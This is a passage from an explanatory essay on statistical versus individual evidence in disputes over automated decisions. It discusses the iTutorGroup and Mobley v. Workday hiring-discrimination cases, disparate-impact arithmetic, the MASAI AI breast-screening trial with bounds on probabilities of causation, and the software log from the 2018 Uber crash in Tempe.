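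In a civil case, the organiser only has to show that his claim is more likely true than not. The probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1%, so it seems that the man should lose. Most people find this unjust, and by the same reasoning the organiser could collect from all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who had already paid. The case still seems unjust if 990 of the 1,000 got in without paying, so the narrow margin can't be the whole problem.

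Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a court needs evidence with the right causal connection to what the defendant did. If a witness reports seeing the man climb the fence, his climbing it presumably caused the report. The attendance figures have no such connection to him in particular.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher ask instead whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant were innocent. They call this sensitivity. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence. The attendance figures would hardly have changed, with 989 people failing to pay instead of 990.

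On this argument, courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. The law gives people a reason to behave well only if their own behaviour affects what happens to them. If a court held every spectator liable based on the attendance figures, a spectator would gain nothing by paying, because he would lose the lawsuit either way.

The main reply, which Frederick Schauer makes in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Courts trust an eyewitness because people in similar conditions usually see correctly, and they trust a DNA match because coincidental matches are rare. If eyewitnesses in such conditions are right 90% of the time, it seems odd to accept their word and reject statistical evidence that is right 99% of the time.

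Schauer is right that evidence about one person always relies on generalisations about others, but the difference that Enoch and colleagues describe remains. The witness's reliability is a statistic, yet what she reports still depends on what this man did. If a court insists on such evidence, the organiser recovers nothing from the 990 people who cheated him. A court may reasonably accept that when the alternative is to make someone pay regardless of his conduct.

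The argument applies less well to Loomis, because the crimes that COMPAS forecasts haven't happened and so can't have caused any evidence. The judge's view of Loomis's future, based on his arrests and his failures under supervision, was also a generalisation from other people. Courts can't avoid such reasoning if they may consider future danger. Punishment for what he has already done doesn't depend on a forecast, which supports the Wisconsin court's rule that scores must not determine a sentence's severity.

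A Houston teacher's score came from her own pupils' tests, so it depended at least partly on her work. The philosophers' objection is therefore weaker here than the complaint that she couldn't check the calculation.

It applies most strongly to the woman with the broken hip. A nurse can find out in a few minutes whether she can get out of bed now, but a 17-day forecast made when she arrived would be the same either way.

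## Rejected job applicants and wrongs that only statistics show

An employer can discriminate against an applicant without leaving any sign of it in her file. Every entry may be correct, the software may have followed the employer's rule exactly, and the reason she receives for her rejection may be true. The discrimination then appears only when someone compares the results of many applicants. In one US case about hiring software, an applicant found the discrimination on her own, but in another, a judge told the applicant that his own experience wasn't enough.

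### One applicant and two birth dates

iTutorGroup, a group of three companies that taught English online to students in China, hired tutors in the United States. A woman over 55 applied, and the software rejected her immediately. According to HR Dive, she applied again about a day later with identical information except for a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records, she complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US laws against job discrimination, and the agency sued in May 2022.

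The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified people this way. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled, agreeing to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants (EEOC, 2023). The company has stopped hiring tutors in the US, but if it starts again, it must interview the people it rejected.

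The law firm Seyfarth Shaw points out that the complaint described only a rule about birth dates and never mentioned AI, although news reports often describe this as an AI case. The rule was so simple that one pair of applications could expose it. The woman changed one fact and got a different result, as the auditor did by deleting the stranger's debt. But her two applications couldn't show that the cut-off was 55, that men had a different one, or that the software had rejected 200 other people. To show those things, the EEOC needed the rule itself or other applicants' records.

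### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The EEOC accused iTutorGroup of deliberately treating people differently because of their age. Disparate impact, by contrast, is about results and doesn't require intent. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma for its better jobs in North Carolina, where 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had finished high school. The company couldn't show that the diploma had much to do with doing those jobs well.

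Under a rule of thumb in guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a pass rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic origin, but the same arithmetic works for age. If 60 of 100 younger applicants and 36 of 100 older ones pass a screening tool, the ratio of the older group's pass rate to the younger group's is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6, which is below 0.8.

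The ratio ignores the number of applicants, so an auditor also needs a significance test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the gap. Overall, 96 of the 200 applicants passed, or 48%. The test divides the gap by its standard error, as SAS did with the Houston teachers' scores:

z = (0.60 − 0.36) / √(0.48 × 0.52 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 3.4

If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such samples.

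If only 10 people from each group apply, and 5 younger and 3 older applicants pass, the ratio is again 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 65% of the time. If one more older applicant had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8. In a large sample, the ratio can look acceptable even when the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 6,000 of 10,000 younger applicants and 5,700 of 10,000 older ones pass, the ratio is 0.95, well above 0.8. But 300 fewer older applicants pass, and chance would very rarely produce a gap this large.

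Even a large and significant gap may have nothing to do with the tool. Here are the same 200 applicants, divided by the job they applied for:

| | Younger applicants who passed | Older applicants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| Office job | 15 of 50 | 27 of 90 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

Within each job, the tool passes both groups at the same rate. The overall gap arises because most older people applied for the job with the lower pass rate. Combining jobs can also hide discrimination. If 60 of 100 younger applicants and 36 of 100 older ones pass for one job, and the reverse happens for another, the total is 96 of 200 for both groups. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role.

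### Accurate explanations of an unlawful pattern

Suppose a screening tool passes everyone who has earned a software certificate in the past five years and rejects everyone else. Sixty of the 100 younger applicants have one, compared with 36 of the 100 older applicants. The 40 younger and 64 older applicants who are rejected all get the same explanation, that they lack a recent certificate. The explanation is true, and each of them would have passed with one. Nobody has manipulated the model to hide anything, and it doesn't use age.

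Whether the rule is lawful depends on the gap between the groups and the employer's justification, neither of which is in anyone's file. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which is more lenient, the employer need only show that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age. To find out whether people with certificates do the job better, the employer would have to compare many workers.

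### Paired tests

The woman who applied to iTutorGroup twice carried out a paired test, in which someone submits two applications that differ in one attribute. Researchers have long used similar methods to test human recruiters. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. The study needed thousands of CVs because a recruiter might prefer one of two similar applicants for reasons unrelated to their names.

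If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor can check whether birth date affected one application by changing only the date and comparing the two results. An auditor who does this for 1,000 real applications and gets a different result in 30 learns how often the date matters and which 30 people it affected. The same test therefore provides both statistics and evidence about individual cases.

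Paired tests can also expose faults unrelated to protected groups. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a test that journalists ran on Retorio, a tool that assesses job candidates from videos. The same video got a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass men and women at identical rates and still be useless for choosing staff. Narayanan says he knows of no vendor of such tools that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance.

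However, a paired test that changes only the applicant's birth date would find no problem with the certificate rule, just as a test that changes only recorded race can miss a model's discrimination through postcodes. Finding disparate impact still requires comparing outcomes between groups.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. According to the July 2024 court order in *Mobley v. Workday*, he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

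The judge had dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice.

Some rough arithmetic supports her. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' claim, citing a Workday witness, that employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But someone applying for competitive jobs, with a 2% chance each time, would have a 13% chance of getting no offers from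 100 applications. The rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application, but a simple filter for a required qualification could also have produced it.

Mobley amended his complaint, and in July 2024 the judge let the disparate-impact claims proceed but rejected the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let people aged 40 and over join the age claim if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". That means Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, didn't recommend the person, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application itself. One of the disputed tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and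 reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and different rates of rejection. Judge Rita Lin answered that Workday's system either has a disparate impact on older applicants or it doesn't, and that this question concerns the whole group. An applicant doesn't have to show that she would have got the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Her qualifications could still affect whether she gets any money. Lin suggested that a trial could first decide whether Workday is liable and must change its system, and then deal with individual damages.

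Several rulings in 2026 have allowed the case to continue. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, although two federal appeals courts have said they can't. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that claims under California law can also proceed because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California.

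One plaintiff's disability claim shows how much harder it is to describe what software did to a particular person. She has survived cancer and has asthma. In March, Lin dismissed her claim because she hadn't said how the tools discriminated against people with physical disabilities. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that screening software could detect either condition. The plaintiffs then alleged that it could pick up indirect signs, such as employment gaps and medical leave, and Lin allowed the revised claim in June. Lin hasn't decided whether the allegation is true. A paired test that compares the plaintiff's CV with a copy in which the employment gap is filled could help to find out.

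### Workday's attempt to break up the group

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants, which would include everyone who fits the definition, not only those who sign up. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

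If Workday is right about the missing ages, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, because nobody can compare pass rates by age without knowing the applicants' ages. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute, which could work for comparing large groups even if it gets some individuals' ages wrong.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. People who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the features made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the pass rates of all applicants, by age, at both kinds of employer.

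Workday also says its tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of deliberate discrimination, but the designer of the certificate rule could give the same answer.

### Less help from the federal government

The plaintiffs can expect little further help from the federal government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, an executive order of 23 April 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on checking AI hiring tools for disparate impact, and in September 2025 it told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

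Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act since 2005. But a rejected applicant sees only her own result, while a federal agency can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court. Without the agencies' help, applicants have to find lawyers willing to sue before they have the statistics.

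### What a pattern doesn't prove about one person

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered how much a statistical pattern could prove about one death sentence. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, had been convicted of killing a white police officer during a robbery in Georgia. His lawyers relied on a study, led by David Baldus, of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black.

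The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The majority held that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that the study couldn't prove this. In a dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that in cases about as serious as McCleskey's, juries had imposed death 34% of the time when the victim was white and 14% when the victim was Black. If the cases were otherwise comparable, about 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a white person would have been spared had the victim been Black, though the figures can't show whether McCleskey was one of them.

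The same calculation for the screening tool is less favourable to the individual. If the two groups of 100 were equally suitable, 60 older applicants should have passed instead of 36, so the rule wrongly rejected 24. Each of the 64 older applicants who failed has only a 24 in 64 (37.5%) chance of being one of them. If each had to prove that she was more likely than not to have passed under a fair rule, all 64 would lose, even though the employer had wronged 24 of them.

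US employment law avoids this result by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once plaintiffs prove a general practice of deliberate discrimination, courts presume that the employer discriminated against each applicant in the group. The employer must then show that it rejected a particular person for lawful reasons. This makes sense because the employer has the records, or should have kept them. The German presumption that a SCHUFA score was decisive has much the same rationale.

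Lost pay can be divided among people, unlike a death sentence. When nobody can establish who would have got the jobs, US appeals courts have allowed judges to share the lost pay among everyone who might have got one. Each of the 64 would then receive 37.5% of the lost pay for one job. Every payment would be too high or too low, but the employer would pay the right total.

The majority in *McCleskey* accepted statistics more readily in employment cases because hiring decisions involve fewer people and fewer considerations than jury decisions, and an employer can explain them. Every jury, by contrast, is different and weighs countless factors. The case for relying on statistics is stronger when the same program scores every applicant. Workday replies, in effect, that its system resembles the juries because each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to use them.

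### Justifying the system or helping the person

Some scholars conclude that individual explanations are the wrong way to hold automated systems to account. Edwards and Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, so a right to one can give a false impression of control. They put more hope in measures that apply before anyone is harmed, such as impact assessments and certification.

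*Explanation &lt; Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) distinguishes between explaining rules and justifying them. It argues that an organisation is accountable only if it must justify the design and use of its system to someone who can penalise it. Gillis and Simons think this should usually be a regulator with the necessary information and powers, rather than an "isolated" individual. For the certificate rule, the employer would have to justify the requirement to the regulator and say whether it had compared the results by age.

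In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk adds that even a true counterfactual explanation can do harm, because it gives whoever runs the system power over the person who follows the advice. In her example, parents learn from child-protection software what they must change to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. She wants governments to justify whole systems in terms the public can understand, including how those systems distribute benefits and burdens. She writes about the state, but her argument fits the 64 older applicants well, because if each of them earns a certificate, the employer never has to defend a pointless requirement.

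These arguments are convincing about how to find and change a bad rule. They are less useful to someone the rule has already harmed, or who was rejected for another reason. Narayanan is as critical of bias audits as any of these writers, but he is particularly concerned about people getting no explanation or appeal in individual decisions. He points to systems that accused people of welfare fraud, often using flawed data, and gave them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the scandal over one such system brought down the government in 2021. Better statistics could have shown that the Dutch system was unreliable, but a family wrongly accused of fraud also needed someone to correct its file and return its money.

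Even a claim based entirely on statistics depends on individual records. An applicant belongs to the age group in the Workday case only if the AI assessed her application and did not recommend her. Workday told the court in 2025 that, with its customers' consent, it could look up the skills score its software had given a particular applicant. The applicant can't see that score, and a rejection email looks the same whether or not the software scored her.

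## AI in breast screening and what a trial says about one patient

The older job applicants could show that fewer of them were hired because of a rule, but not which of them would have been hired without it. Patients can face the same problem. A randomised trial may give a hospital good reason to use an AI system, but a patient harmed under that system often can't tell from the trial whether the AI was responsible. Breast screening is a useful example because researchers in Sweden have tested one system on more than 100,000 women.

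### The MASAI trial

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Two radiologists normally read each one. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to have cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the images to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored the images from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms meant to get each score. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

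The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but a radiologist made every final decision.

In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in 208 of the 2,875 women who scored 10, or one in 14. Among the 30,464 who scored 1 to 7, they found it in six, about one in 5,000. These figures don't include cancers the radiologists missed. To count those, the researchers followed the women for two years and recorded interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

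Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening. The results on interval cancers followed in January 2026, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
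|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the number of cancers that screening found divided by the total number of cancers, which for the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall for more tests.

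### What the results justify

The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success in advance as at most 20% more interval cancers with AI support. The researchers accepted this margin because the AI would also save work. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result therefore narrowly met the target, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. Gommers made the same point in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), noting that the trial was too small to show superiority.

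Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have made the woman ill, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The main worry is in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 with AI and 45 without. But about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, where unnecessary treatment is most likely.

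Even with these doubts, a health service has good grounds for adopting the system, and it doesn't need an explanation of any woman's score to make that decision. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and false alarms were about as common as before. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in this way.

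The trial is weaker evidence for a hospital with different software or less experienced staff. The 16 radiologists read all the images at one centre, the images came from one type of X-ray machine, and 14 of the radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than five years. The researchers also didn't record race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the system works equally well across ethnic groups.

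### Validation or explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that medicine should rely on this kind of evidence. They think current methods of explaining AI decisions about individual patients are unlikely to earn doctors' trust, make the decisions transparent or reduce bias. They recommend thorough validation instead, which means testing a model's performance both where its developers built it and elsewhere, and they warn against making explanations a condition for using AI in clinics.

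For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the model's output. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* tested seven ways of producing one. The researchers turned each heat map into an outline of the suspected problem, such as a collapsed lung, and measured how well it matched the true location. All seven methods did significantly worse than human experts. Grad-CAM did best, but its gap with the experts was widest on small problems and those with complicated shapes, which are the ones a radiologist would most want help with.

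A heat map that highlights the wrong part of an image may still be accurate, because the model may have relied on that part. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't easily tell whether the model or the heat map was at fault. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, from April 2026, finds that explanation methods remain unstable, disagree with one another and often poorly reflect how the model works.

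The marks in the MASAI trial are instead meant to show where there may be a tumour. A radiologist can check each mark by looking at the image, so it hardly matters to her whether it explains the score. The trial also tested the marks as part of the whole procedure, so any tendency to mislead radiologists would have worsened the AI group's results.

Even after thorough validation, a doctor has to decide whether the program is right about her patient. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues argue for explanations in intensive care. They hope explanations will increase confidence, give doctors insights they can act on, and promote fairness and safety. They accept that doctors may have to balance explanations against performance.

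It is reasonable to want an explanation, but one helps only if it makes wrong predictions easier to spot. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make these errors harder to recognise. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, are more sympathetic to explanations but warn that a persuasive one may be little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

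Doctors can often do better by looking at facts the model doesn't have. In the MASAI interim analysis, radiologists recalled 440 women whose images had scored 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The bioethicist Melissa McCradden and the lawyer Ian Stedman defend this sort of judgment in the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024). They call it "problematic" to require explanations of single predictions at present, but they say a doctor must weigh many other factors even when a tool is accurate and well validated. The doctor must also be able to defend the decision legally, and a radiologist who ignored a lump because of a score of 2 would struggle to do so.

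### Babic and Cohen's legal argument

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to explanation requirements in law generally. They imagine a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why he didn't get parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner hasn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. That reason fits the morning's decisions, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas.

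In Babic and Cohen's view, a company that relies on LIME or SHAP behaves like the clerk, because it presents reasons drawn from a simple stand-in model as the real ones. If the prisoner acts on the clerk's answer, he might spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference. He also can't use that answer to judge whether the decision deserves blame, because blame depends on the actual reasons.

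They call explanations insincere partly because two applicants can receive different ones from the same model. That complaint seems too strong, because in a complicated model a higher test score may help one applicant a lot and another very little, so both explanations can be accurate. The broader worry is well founded, since explanations have often failed tests against the models they describe.

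Babic and Cohen also respond to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people mostly need a justification. On her account, a bank that refuses a loan can cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if something else produced the refusal. They reply with the example of a racist judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and cites their lack of remorse, a reason he never uses against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and only a comparison of many cases exposes him. Hadfield's standard would still help catch decisions that nobody could justify, but it can't be the only check.

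Babic and Cohen would make simple, readable models the default without requiring them everywhere, since a readable model may be less accurate when the input is an image with millions of pixels. But for decisions such as who gets a donated kidney, they would give up some accuracy, because a patient who loses out may want to appeal and should be able to see what counted against her.

Screening is different because the woman and the clinic both want to find any cancer she has, and women don't compete with each other for a correct result. She therefore has less reason to ask why the program gave its result and more reason to ask how often it is right. Her interests change if the clinic misses her cancer.

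### One missed cancer

Karin, an invented patient, had a mammogram in the AI group. The program gave it a score of 4, and the only radiologist who read it saw nothing suspicious. A year later she found a lump, and it was cancer. She wants to know whether two radiologists working without AI would have found it earlier.

Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), study the probability of necessity (PN), which fits her question. PN is the chance that a harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. Here the cause is AI-supported reading instead of standard reading, and the harm is an interval cancer.

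A trial measures the rate of harm with AI, p1, and without it, p0. Rounded, the MASAI rates are p1 = 0.0016 and p0 = 0.0018, or 16 and 18 interval cancers per 10,000 women. The trial can't show how far these are the same women, because radiologists read each woman's images in only one of the two ways. Two extreme possibilities fit the rates equally well:

| Per 10,000 women | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
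|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer either way | 16 | 0 |
| Only with AI | 0 | 16 |
| Only without AI | 2 | 18 |
| Neither way | 9,982 | 9,966 |

With the greatest overlap, AI saves two women and harms nobody, so Karin would have had an interval cancer anyway and PN is 0. With no overlap, AI saves 18 women and harms 16 others. Karin is then one of the 16, and PN is 1. In general, a randomised trial puts PN between these limits:

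max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

For Karin, the lower limit is 0 because p1 is smaller than p0, and the upper limit is 1 because (1 − 0.0018)/0.0016 is far above 1. The trial supports using the AI, but it doesn't narrow the range of possible answers to her question.

A larger trial would measure the 16 and the 18 more precisely but still wouldn't reveal the overlap. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that this limit holds even for the best possible data.

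Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by calculating it separately for different kinds of patient and averaging the results. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a study of 192 breast-cancer patients that estimated a related quantity, the share of all patients for whom the suspected cause made the difference. The range shrank from 0–23.7% to 0–16.8%, but the data still couldn't rule out zero.

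Tian and Pearl show that records from ordinary practice can also help. Suppose clinics outside the trial choose when to use AI, and use it for half of 10,000 women. Twenty women have interval cancers, including five whose images the clinics read with AI. Based on the trial's results, only 18 would have had one if no clinic had used AI. Taking the AI away can change the result only for women who had it, so at least two of those five would not have had interval cancers without it, and PN is at least 40% for that group. This can happen even when AI helps on average, if clinics choose the wrong women for it. The calculation assumes that the clinics' patients resemble the women in the trial.

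### When the risk doubles

Karin could learn much more from a trial with a worse result for AI. If p1 were 0.003 and p0 were 0.001, there would be 30 interval cancers per 10,000 women with AI and 10 without. Even if the 10 women were all among the 30, the other 20 would have had interval cancers only because of the AI. PN would be at least 20/30, or 0.67.

When p1 is greater than p0, the lower limit can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p1/p0. A relative risk of 2 gives a lower limit of 0.5. This is the basis of a rule of thumb that courts have often used in cases about drugs and chemicals. If exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, they treat the exposure as more likely than not to have caused the claimant's illness.

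Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative. A claimant who meets it has a PN above 0.5, provided that the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise comparable, as random assignment makes them on average. But PN can also be above 0.5 when the rule isn't met. With a relative risk of 1.5, for example, PN can be anywhere from 0.33 to 1 when the harm is rare. A court that treats a relative risk below 2 as proof against the claimant mistakes the lower limit of PN for its actual value.

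PN equals exactly 1 − 1/RR only if the exposure never protects anyone. That assumption may be plausible for a poison, but not for a program that marks tumours radiologists might overlook. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes another way the relative risk can be too low. If a chemical makes people ill years earlier than they would otherwise have been, a long study may count nearly as many cases among unexposed people as among exposed people, which favours the manufacturer.

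The MASAI results are far below a doubled risk. Even if AI support raised the rate of interval cancers by 18%, the upper end of the confidence interval, the lower limit on PN would be only 0.15. Karin would need other evidence to win under the "more likely than not" standard.

### What her images can add

The first question is whether anyone could have seen the tumour. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases they still found nothing abnormal, and in 37 they saw signs that the original readers had potentially missed. If Karin's images are like those 82, two radiologists without AI would almost certainly have missed the tumour as well, so her PN is close to zero.

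If the tumour is visible, the decision record matters. If the program had scored her images 10 and marked the right spot, and two radiologists had dismissed the mark, it would be hard to blame the AI. But her images scored 4, so they got no second reading and no marks, and the low score may have made the radiologist less suspicious. Lång and colleagues designed the trial partly to use this effect, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a woman's risk was low.

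The next step is to estimate what standard reading would have found. An investigator could mix Karin's old images with a large number of ordinary ones and give them to 20 pairs of radiologists, without showing them the score or saying that anyone developed cancer, since a tumour is easier to see for someone who knows it is there. If 14 of the 20 pairs recall her, the chance that standard reading would have caught the cancer is roughly 70%, though with so few pairs the margin of error is wide. That figure is a statistic, but it is evidence about her case in a way that the trial's 16 and 18 are not, because every reading behind it is of her own images.

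Rerunning the program can't replace this test, because the dispute is about what human readers would have done. Rerunning it can confirm her score, but only with the version the clinic used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that an older version of Transpara gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one to 93.5%.

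A woman in the other half of the trial, whose cancer two radiologists missed without AI, could ask whether they would have found it with AI support. The researchers never ran the program on her images during the trial, but someone could do so now. Even a score of 10 wouldn't prove that radiologists using AI would have found her cancer, because in the interim analysis they recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with that score.

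Even a PN of 70% wouldn't be enough for Karin to win a lawsuit. She would also have to show that finding the tumour a year earlier would have improved her health, and usually that the clinic had been careless. A clinic that followed a procedure with results like MASAI's may have acted reasonably even if she would have been better off without that procedure.

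## Crashes of self-driving cars and the use of vehicle records

Someone investigating Karin's missed cancer would have her images and her score, but no record of what the radiologist noticed. An automated car's log can contain much more, including what the software detected and predicted, and how the car responded, every fraction of a second. Since many cars run the same software, a fault that investigators find in one car's log may exist in all of them.

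### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

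The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. The log shows how the software classified her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
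| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. But whenever it changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

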